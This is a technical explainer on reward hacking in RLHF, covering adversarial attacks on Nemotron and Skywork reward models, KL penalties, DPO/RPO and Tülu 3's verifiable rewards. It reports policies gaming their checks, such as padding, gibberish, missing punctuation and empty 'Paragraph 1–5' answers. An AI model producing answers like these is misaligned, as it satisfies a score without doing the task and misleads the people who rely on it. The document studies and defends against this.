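They ran the experiment four times each with the length penalty λ at 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy's wording more confident and its answers less accurate on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem. The wording may have become more confident because hedges use up tokens and lower the score, so the policy learns to drop them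 first.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases like these and concluded that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it. They recommend measuring confidence and flattery along with length in the trained policy's own answers. The published results for Nano and Rufus-Air don't include such measurements, so either length penalty could have moved the bias unnoticed.

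### Attacks on released reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to look for the reward model weaknesses that a policy in ordinary training finds by chance. Most of the team worked at Nvidia and two of the three reward models they targeted were Nvidia's own, so this was not an outside test, although the company had little to gain from a bad result.

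The attack uses a second reward model to help identify poor answers. If the target's score for an answer is above what the original policy's answers usually get, the attacking policy receives

reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21. An answer that both models like, with scores of 3 and 1, earns −7. The policy therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

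An attack succeeded if the target ranked the policy's answer above an ordinary one and the judge ranked it below. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on each reward model for three times the optimal training time.

| Reward model | Success rate of the attacking policy | Success rate of the overtrained policy |
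|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The attacks exploited crude surface features, which differed between reward models. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. All three were among the top models on RewardBench at the time. The largest model was also vulnerable, although people judged attacks on it successful slightly less often.

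The overtrained policy is closer than the attacks to what happens in practice. In a related experiment with synthetic preferences, an overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacks show how bad an answer can be and still score well, but not how often normal training would produce one.

Attacks on one Nemotron reward model did not work on the other, which is a reason to combine different reward models. However, the attack method can only find answers on which two reward models disagree, so it would miss a weakness they share.

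The automatic judges were not always reliable either. Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, classified only 24 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, compared with 83 percent for the human judges. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that a language model acting as a judge can also wrongly rate the bad answers as good.

They then paired about 1,000 of the bad answers with ordinary ones and marked the ordinary answers as better. They trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original preferences. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. In the synthetic experiment, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training too long did less harm.

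The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 bad answers made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. Bukharin and colleagues retrained only reward models with 8 billion parameters, and the RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. They did not retrain the released Nemotron models, so it is unknown whether two rounds would be enough at that size.

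## Limits on how far training pursues the reward score

Bukharin and colleagues made a reward model harder to exploit by training it on bad answers. A developer can also restrict the policy so it keeps writing the kinds of answers the reward model can judge. The most common restriction is the KL penalty, which Meta used for Llama 2.

### The KL penalty in Llama 2

When Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO, each answer earned this reward:

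reward = score − β × KL(policy ‖ original policy)

The score is the whitened combination of safety and helpfulness, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues write that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, as earlier studies had found. They publish no run without the penalty and give no figures for its effect.

The KL divergence can be estimated from a single answer by adding up the logarithm, for each token, of the policy's probability divided by the original policy's. If the policy gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability 10 percent higher than the original did, the estimate is 200 × log 1.1, or about 19. Meta set β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which would lower this answer's score by 0.19, and to 0.005 for the models with 34 and 70 billion, which would lower it by 0.095. Whitened scores normally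 have a standard deviation of 1, so a fairly small gain in score would offset either penalty.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give the standard formula for where such training would end if it ran to completion. The best policy under a fixed reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/β)

With β at 0.01, full optimization would multiply the likelihood of one answer relative to another by e^10, or about 22,000, if it scored 0.1 higher. The policy would then write almost nothing except the top-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. At Meta's settings, the penalty alone would have been a weak limit. The short training, at most 400 iterations, probably mattered at least as much. Meta decided when to stop using evaluations on held-out prompts, but it does not describe them. If they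 relied on the same reward model, Meta could not have used them to detect that the policy was exploiting it.

The penalty is also the same for a policy that learns to give correct answers as for one that learns to pad them, if both move equally far from the reference model. This is why a more reliable reward model can justify a weaker penalty, as in the WARM experiments.

### How DPO can overfit

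Meta said it chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 because of compute and performance, and did not cite reward hacking as a reason. A policy trained with DPO has no reward model to exploit directly, but it can still learn unintended behavior from the preference pairs.

DPO applies the ranking loss to the policy's implicit rewards:

loss = −log σ(β × [log ratio of the chosen answer − log ratio of the rejected answer])

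Each log ratio compares the policy with the reference model. Before training, both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training lowers them to −5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one. With Meta's β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31, even though the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the answer the annotator preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has compared.

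The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers even when they were almost equally good or the annotator made a mistake.

Meta added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that grows when the chosen answer becomes less likely. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probabilities both up and down. Meta observed that this could make answers repeat themselves at the end or stop abruptly. It presents both changes as ways to make training more stable and gives no figures for either.

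### Reward-aware preference optimization in Nemotron-4

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes the same weakness. During DPO, the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected answers kept dropping while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answer was good. The policy also tended to overfit if training went on long enough, and a gain on one benchmark, such as the chat test MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU. Nvidia doesn't give results from these runs.

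Like Meta, Nvidia added a term that supports the chosen answers. It also developed a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), because DPO uses only the order of the two answers. Some rejected answers are almost as good as the chosen ones, and DPO teaches the policy to avoid them anyway, which Nvidia calls "unlearning" them. RPO uses the size of the difference as well. It compares two gaps:

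a = β × [log ratio of the chosen answer − log ratio of the rejected answer]

b = η × [reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer]

The first is the gap implied by the policy, and the second comes from the reward model, with η set to 1. The loss is

loss = σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

σ(b) is the probability that the chosen answer wins according to the reward model, and σ(a) is the same probability according to the policy. The loss is zero when the two probabilities match. The table shows a case where the reward model scores the chosen answer only 0.2 points higher, which gives it a 55 percent chance of winning.

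| Gap implied by the policy | DPO loss | RPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.711 |

DPO keeps increasing the reward gap beyond 3, while RPO reduces it to 0.2. Sun and colleagues, also at Nvidia, show that DPO with its usual loss is the special case of RPO in which the reward gap is infinite, so DPO treats every preference as if the chosen answer were infinitely better.

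RPO can still pass on the reward model's errors. In the earlier example, the padded answer F scored 9 and the best answer, A, scored 6, so RPO would train the policy toward a gap of 3 in favor of F. DPO would also favor F and would keep widening the gap past 3. Nvidia introduced RPO to prevent overfitting and does not mention reward hacking in this context, so any benefit against reward hacking is an inference. Because RPO depends only on the gap, the likelihoods of both answers can still fall together. Nvidia kept the extra term for the chosen answers, with a smaller weight.

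### Three rounds of RPO

Nvidia started RPO from the DPO checkpoint and ran three rounds on 300,000 preference pairs. Each round used the previous round's policy as both its starting point and its reference model, so three rounds could move the policy further from the DPO checkpoint than a single round with the same β.

| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
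| SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. MMLU and GSM8K scores improved with each round, but HumanEval fell in the second round and MT-Bench in the third, although Nvidia writes that the model kept improving with each round. The drop on MT-Bench may be noise. When Sun and colleagues compared two sets of training prompts over three runs each, MT-Bench scores varied too much to show which set was better, although the reward scores did show it.

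Most of the gain came in the first round of RPO, including 16.5 points on IFEval. Nvidia attributes the gains to RPO, but the RPO stage also used almost twice as many pairs as the DPO stage and filtered them less strictly. Nvidia doesn't report a run that continued with DPO on the larger dataset, so the effect of the new loss is unclear. The table doesn't show the trade-off between benchmarks that Nvidia had seen with DPO. Only MT-Bench fell in the DPO stage, by 0.09, perhaps because the extra term and a single pass through the data had already limited the overfitting.

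### RPO on the policy's latest answers

Nemotron-4's version of RPO learns from pairs collected in advance. Sun and colleagues also describe an online version, in which the current policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Suppose three answers get rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With η at 1, those rewards give target shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. A policy that hasn't moved from its reference model has implied shares of one third each. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely, until the implied shares match the targets.

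RPO training stops at the same policy that a KL penalty of strength β/η would produce if training ran to completion. RPO therefore limits the policy much as Llama 2's penalty does, and a low β weakens both limits. The online version also brings back a risk that DPO avoids, because the reward model has to score the new kinds of output that the policy produces as it changes.

The paper's experiments were not designed to detect that risk. Sun and colleagues treated the scores from Nemotron-4's reward model as the true measure of quality, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. This gives a clean comparison of how well each algorithm raises a given score, but a policy that exploited the reward model would have counted as a better one.

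### Stronger limits in Tülu 3's preference training

The Allen Institute for AI published more detailed results for its Tülu 3 models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They released the models, data and code.

Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. Without this step, a long answer can build up a large log ratio from tiny changes in the probabilities of many tokens. If every token becomes 1 percent more likely, a 500-token answer gains about 5 and a 100-token answer about 1, but both gain 0.01 per token. They expect the division to reduce the preference for length that human and automatic judges often have. It also changes the scale of β. For a 300-token answer, their β of 5 acts like a β of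 0.017 in ordinary DPO, which is a weaker limit than Meta's 0.1 for Llama 3.

To choose the settings, they trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model averaged 55.7 across their benchmarks before this training.

| Learning rate | β | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
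| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

In the first four runs, each increase in β raised the score. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth also raised it, and training for one pass instead of three raised it more. Each of these changes keeps the policy closer to its starting point. With the weakest limit, the policy lost almost nine points.

Lambert and colleagues present these results as a search for good settings and don't discuss them as overoptimization. The measurements are still evidence that preference training can go too far, although each setting appears only once and the scores include some noise. Overfitting to a fixed dataset is enough to explain the damage.

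Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 in the same search. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, scored 51.8 and 52.9. PPO, using a reward model trained on the same dataset, also did slightly better with the stronger penalty, scoring 54.5 with β at 0.0325 and 55.5 with β at 0.05. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model.

### Comparing DPO with PPO

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared the two algorithms more carefully. They trained a reward model on the pairs they used for DPO, gave PPO the same prompts, and tried four values of β from 0.01 to 0.05. PPO's average score stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO needed roughly 14 times as much machine time.

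The team trained the reward model only once and did not tune it, partly because a good score on reward model benchmarks does not guarantee a better policy. They think more tuning could have improved PPO. Like the Llama 3 team, they chose an algorithm based on cost and results, and their comparison doesn't show which algorithm is more prone to reward hacking.

Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO, in which a reward model repeatedly picks the better of two answers from the current policy. They trained the reward model on general preferences, then on pairs of answers to maths problems. After 200,000 training episodes on such problems, the policy had improved little or not at all on GSM8K and got worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried different sampling temperatures and KL penalties.

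This could be reward hacking, in which the policy learned to write incorrect solutions that the reward model scored highly. But the report does not say whether the reward rose while the MATH score fell. A reward model that could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones would also explain the result.

Rejection sampling brought only small gains for the compute it needed. Lambert and colleagues found that public models were often poor at picking the best of several answers. Results were much better when the candidates included the original answer from the dataset, which the judge could keep if the new answers were worse.

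### A fixed check instead of a reward model

For the last training stage, Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

reward = v − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here v is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. An answer that reaches the length limit without ending gets a penalty of 10. The team calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and uses PPO to train the policy. An answer with a KL divergence of 20 loses 2 points when β is 0.1 and 0.2 points when β is 0.01, both small compared with the 10 points for passing.

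The training set had about 30,000 prompts of three kinds. For 7,473 GSM8K problems, the program compared the last number in the answer with the known solution. For 7,500 MATH problems, it extracted the final answer and compared that instead. The other 14,973 prompts combined ordinary instructions with constraints, such as using a certain word or writing a certain number of paragraphs, and a separate function checked each type of constraint.

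Lambert and colleagues first trained on each of three kinds of prompt separately, with β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The share of training answers that passed the check rose for all three, and some of the resulting models beat the starting model on each matching test set. But for GSM8K and MATH, letting the policy move further from the starting model did not necessarily increase its reward. The average score across all benchmarks did not always improve either.

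They also found that training from the SFT model reached the same reward on GSM8K as training from the DPO model, but the policy had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test set results. Preference training can therefore reduce how far the policy has to move in the next stage.

### Adding the reward model's score

In another experiment on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. They tried six values of β, from 0.1 to 0.001. The verifiable reward alone gave better GSM8K results, and the combined reward made the average across benchmarks noisier. They summarize this as "Do Not Use the Scores from RM" (reward model).

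The result is consistent with the policy exploiting the reward model, but Lambert and colleagues say only that the score added noise. They don't report how the score changed during training or show examples of answers it overrated. On school maths problems, a program can already check what matters most, so a second score adds little and can easily distract from it. The advice may not apply to prompts such as requests for a short story, where no program can check the quality.

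The reward model still had an indirect role. PPO uses a value model to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn, and these predictions help estimate how much each part of the answer contributed to the reward. Lambert and colleagues got their best GSM8K results, and higher average scores, when they initialized the value model from a general reward model instead of the DPO model. The value model affects how PPO learns from the reward, but not which answers pass the check.

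### Overoptimization of verifiable rewards

Lowering β let the policy move further from its starting point, and the average benchmark score usually fell as the policy moved away. Lambert and colleagues report this under the heading "Overoptimization Happens". The finding concerns verifiable rewards, so it is not evidence that Tülu 3 exploited a reward model.

The Tülu 3 result also differs from the gold and proxy experiment, where both scores judged the same answers. In Tülu 3, the reward measured mathematics, while the falling average also covered knowledge, coding, safety and other skills. A policy trained for 13 passes on the same maths problems may get better at them and forget other things. This counts as overoptimization if the goal is a generally capable model, but forgetting explains the drop just as well as any exploitation of the check would.

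Some of the final runs with the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 percent on GSM8K and 84.8 percent on IFEval, but they tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The released model scored 87.6 and 82.4 percent on those two benchmarks. Compared with the DPO model it started from, its overall average rose from 64.4 to 64.8, but its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5 and its TruthfulQA score from 56.1 to 55.0.

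One exception was the comparison with and without the reward model's score, where the policy that had moved furthest from the starting model also had the highest average. Lambert and colleagues mention this without explaining it. The exception shows that distance is only a rough warning sign, since the policy can also move in a useful direction.

The 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed during the final run. Its KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a lower learning rate. The report gives β for this run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. With a KL divergence below 1, either value would have made the penalty less than 0.7 points, compared with 10 points for passing the check, so the learning rate is a more plausible explanation than the penalty. In earlier trials with a higher learning rate, the KL divergence could rise sharply at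 the start, and the average score dropped noticeably.

### Answers that satisfy only the check

The clearest examples of exploitation come from the prompts with constraints. Lambert and colleagues inspected answers from runs with high KL divergence and found that, with β at 0.01, the policy had overoptimized the check and no longer wrote anything meaningful. They don't report how often this happened or when in training it began.

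For comparison, they show five answers from a run with β at 0.1, which they describe as not overoptimized. Each prompt asks for the length of a pen in centimeters and adds a constraint. When the constraint was to avoid three unusual words, the policy gave a sensible answer of about 14 to 15.5 centimeters. When it had to use one rare word 25 times, it declined on the grounds that this would be tedious.

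But another of these answers does not address the question. The prompt asked for five paragraphs with dividers between them, and the policy wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", without mentioning the pen. A program that counts paragraphs cannot penalize this. A stronger KL penalty may have made such answers less common, but it did not eliminate them.

The three kinds of check differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. A policy can pass the maths checks with poor reasoning or a lucky guess, but it still has to produce the right number. It can pass a check on the number of paragraphs without doing anything else the user asked for. A fixed check avoids the errors of a trained reward model, but it can leave out most of what makes an answer good.

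The constraints also covered only a limited set of instructions, and came from the same list that IFEval uses. Lambert and colleagues therefore built a second test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 new constraints. The table shows the results before and after training on verifiable rewards.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1% | 23.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 82.4% | 24.3% |
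| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 82.6% | 26.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 83.2% | 27.8% |

Lambert and colleagues suspect that models with high IFEval scores have overfitted to the benchmark's particular constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on new constraints was just as wide after DPO, before training on verifiable rewards, so that training did not create it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model has a similar gap, scoring 80.6 percent on IFEval and 26.1 percent on the new constraints, so the new constraints may also be harder. For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the team left out the constraint prompts because those prompts had helped little in early runs. The team trained it only on MATH problems for 75 steps, and its MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 percent.

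## Why a better reward model test score may not give a better model

Penalties and fixed checks limit the damage a flawed reward model can do, but developers also want to start with a good one. Running RLHF with every candidate costs too much, so they first test each reward model on preference pairs it has not trained on and count how often it scores the better answer higher. In 2023, Meta treated this accuracy as a reliable guide to the quality of the final chat model. By the end of 2024, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI had both warned that it may not be.

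### Testing a reward model before training

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the most widely used public test. Its pairs of responses cover ordinary chat, harder chat prompts, safety and reasoning. Some pairs compare working code with code that has a bug.

Meta tested Llama 2's reward models in the same way, but on its own data. Touvron and colleagues called accuracy one of the most important proxies for the chat model's final performance. They wrote that, everything else being equal, a better reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". They supported this with curves showing that accuracy rises with more data and larger models, but the curves don't measure how the trained policies performed.

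The claim was more reasonable for Meta than it would be for a developer using a public benchmark, because Meta held out comparisons from each weekly batch, so its test answers came from the models it was training. A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the source of the pairs. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, picked the preferred text in 75.7 percent of pairs from a Stanford collection of forum posts, but in only 52.8 percent of Meta's helpfulness pairs.

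### From Qwen to Qwen2.5

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes an early reward model that Alibaba trained in two stages, first on a very large set of general comparisons and then on better-annotated comparisons of Qwen's own answers. To keep the prompts varied, the team sorted them with about 6,600 tags and drew a balanced sample. Annotators scored answers that Qwen models of different sizes wrote with different sampling settings.

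| Test pairs | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Qwen without RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Answers that include Qwen with RLHF | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic's "helpful-base" data | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic's "helpful-online" data | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The second stage added 12 points on answers from before RLHF but only 8 on the set that includes answers from after it. This is one of the few published figures on the problem Meta warned about, that a reward model does worse on answers from newer policies. Here again, the gain may have been smaller because the paired answers were closer and so harder to tell apart. But the two sets of Qwen answers looked about equally hard after the first stage, which is some evidence against that explanation. Alibaba doesn't comment on the gap.

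The Qwen report calls accuracy an "important but not exclusive" measure of the reward model. To evaluate the trained policy, the team also had three annotators rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions, and the version trained with PPO clearly beat the SFT version. The report presents the KL penalty as a way to preserve general abilities during RLHF, and its account of RLHF does not mention reward hacking.

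For the next generation, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and Alibaba used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. In the earlier five-answer example, this method would pair B with E. The reward model overrates B and underrates E, so the score gap is 6 although the true gap is 3. The order is still right, which is an advantage of choosing answers far apart. But if the policy also wrote the padded answer F, DPO would train it to write more answers like F.

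Alibaba drew on a wider range of answers for Qwen2.5's reward model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says they came from checkpoints trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, at various stages of training. The team also varied the sampling temperature to make the answers more diverse, and used both human and automatic labelling for the pairs of answers. A policy in training should resemble some of these checkpoints, so fewer of its answers would be unlike those the reward model was trained on. Alibaba doesn't mention that benefit or connect the practice with reward hacking, so the link is an inference.

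The team then trained the policy with GRPO on the same prompts it had used for the reward model. It sampled eight answers per prompt and started with the prompts whose answers varied most in score. A wider spread of scores gives the policy more to learn from, but one badly overrated answer also widens the spread, so this order could expose the policy to some of the reward model's worst mistakes early in training.

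Alibaba also limited where it used the reward model. For maths, coding, instruction following and logic, it built about 150,000 DPO pairs by running code and matching answers, because such tasks are hard to evaluate with a reward model. For Qwen2.5-Turbo, which accepts very long inputs, it ran reinforcement learning only on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute and few reward models could give suitable rewards for them.

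### Alibaba's warning about benchmarks

The Qwen2.5 report compares Alibaba's reward model with three public ones. RMB and PPE are two other public benchmarks, and the last column shows accuracy on Alibaba's internal test of Chinese preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE, objective tasks | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 60.0 |
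| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.6 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 74.0 | 69.1 | 61.1 |

The two Nemotron models rank highest on RewardBench but last on every other benchmark. Athene ranks last on RewardBench but first on RMB. Alibaba suggests that overoptimizing a reward model for one benchmark may trigger Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The reward model could then do worse on other benchmarks and possibly train a worse policy.

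Alibaba applies Goodhart's law one level above reward hacking, because the developer tunes the reward model to the benchmark. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary overfitting is also a special case of the law, with the score on a limited sample as the measure. The table is consistent with Alibaba's explanation but doesn't establish it. The benchmarks cover different subjects and languages, so a reward model could do well on one and badly on another even if nobody had tuned it to either.

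After repeated experiments, Alibaba also concluded that current reward model benchmarks "do not accurately predict the performance of the RL models" trained with the reward model, but it published no results from those experiments. The criticism covers reward model benchmarks in general, including those where Alibaba's model came first, though the company had some reason to play down RewardBench, where its model came third of four.

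Two newer Qwen generations, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, still have no technical report in which the team could show such results. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) cites blog posts for them, from February and April 2026 respectively. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026) still described the Qwen3.5 report as forthcoming.

Lambert and colleagues raised the same problem a month before the Qwen2.5 report, when they explained why they trained Tülu 3's reward model only once and did not tune it. They cited earlier research, including *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compared reward models by their RewardBench scores, how well they chose among 16 answers, and how well the policies trained with them performed. Without a reliable test that took little compute, the Tülu 3 team would have needed a new PPO run to check each attempt to improve the reward model.

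### How the more accurate reward model can train the worse policy

Test accuracy counts every mistake equally, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. The test answers also come from many models instead of the one being trained, and training makes that model produce more of the answers to which the reward model wrongly gives its highest scores.

An invented example shows how these problems combine. Reward models X and Y score five kinds of answer to a factual question:

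| Answer | True quality | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct but brief | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Partly correct | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, with invented sources | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs. Only 40 include an invented source, because the models that supplied the answers rarely produce one. The other 960 are divided evenly among the six possible pairs of the first four answers. X ranks all 960 correctly and gets the other 40 wrong, so its accuracy is 96 percent. Y makes only one kind of mistake, preferring the brief answer to the complete one, but that pair appears 160 times, so its accuracy is 84 percent.

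Y makes more mistakes, but each lowers quality by only one point, for a total of 160. If the 40 pairs with invented sources are spread evenly over the other four answers, X's mistakes lower quality by an average of 4.75 points each, for a total of 190. A test that weighted mistakes by the quality lost would put Y slightly ahead.

X is still the better choice for picking the best of 16 answers. Suppose the policy writes a complete answer 30 percent of the time, a brief one 30 percent of the time, and one with invented sources 0.1 percent of the time. Only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 will contain an answer with invented sources. X nearly always selects a complete answer, and the average quality of its selections is about 7.9, compared with about 7 for Y.

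Reinforcement learning reverses the result. X scores an answer with invented sources 2 points higher than a complete one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, full optimization would multiply the likelihood of the invented-source answer relative to the complete one by e^20, or about 485 million. It was only 300 times less likely before training, so the trained policy would write almost nothing else, and quality would fall to 1. Training with Y would instead lead to brief, correct answers with a quality of 7.

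Real training usually stops long before this point, and a policy that never writes an answer with invented sources can't learn to repeat it. But a developer who looked only at accuracy, or even at best-of-16 results, would still choose X.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) also argues that a badly scaled reward model can do well on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, because they mostly record only which answer scored higher. A DPO-style method can also use the size of the gap between two scores. The objection is largely right, but one of RewardBench 2's six categories does test the size of gaps. If a user asks for a color of the rainbow, for example, a good reward model should leave a larger gap between "red" and a wrong answer than between "red" and "green".

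Gehrmann also points out that a reward model reflects its developer's policies, for instance on when to refuse. Two companies could disagree about which answer to a sensitive prompt is better, and a public benchmark can't match both, so a lower score on such prompts may reflect a different policy rather than a mistake.

### What happened when researchers trained the policies

The best evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from the Allen Institute for AI with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 percent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

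Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model. They measured the results on seven benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores were a good guide to these results, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

They then trained the same SFT model with PPO in separate runs, using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so only figures within a column are comparable.

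| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
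| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest test score gave the best result when selecting among 16 answers but almost no improvement with PPO. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the test.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is about 0.7. Without the three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences, it is about −0.7. A developer can use the benchmark to rule out a terrible reward model, but might end up with a worse model by picking the highest-scoring of the decent ones.

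Malik and colleagues attribute the negative relationship to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had high test scores, but PPO with them raised the policy's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu 3 model descend from the same Llama base model, so even a small difference in later training seems to matter. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used for PPO, also did worse. The gap for mismatched reward models remained when the team used a weaker KL penalty.

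It is unclear why a different starting point does so much harm. In a separate test with 977 prompts, reward models slightly favored answers from their own base model's family. A Tülu policy might therefore have gained reward by imitating Llama's style without improving its answers. Malik and colleagues don't show that this happened, and benchmark scores alone can't show whether a policy hacked the reward or just learned little from it.

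In 2023, Meta had given a different reason for matching the reward model to the policy. It started Llama 2's reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would contain the same knowledge as the chat model. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model without that knowledge could favor invented facts. Alibaba likewise started its 2023 reward model from a Qwen model of the same size as the policy. Both companies avoided a mismatch that a benchmark score would not have revealed.

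Nine well-matched reward models had test scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, so a better reward model made no visible difference. This may be partly because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a policy got worse later in training because it had learned to exploit the reward model, the published result would not show it.

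Other studies also found a difference between using a reward model to select answers and using its scores for training. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores also picked better from sampled answers to coding and maths problems. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reports that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. According to Gehrmann, the same research found that a reward model's weak spots predicted the trained policy's performance better than the reward model's average score did. This makes sense if training pushes the policy towards those weak spots, as it does with reward model X.

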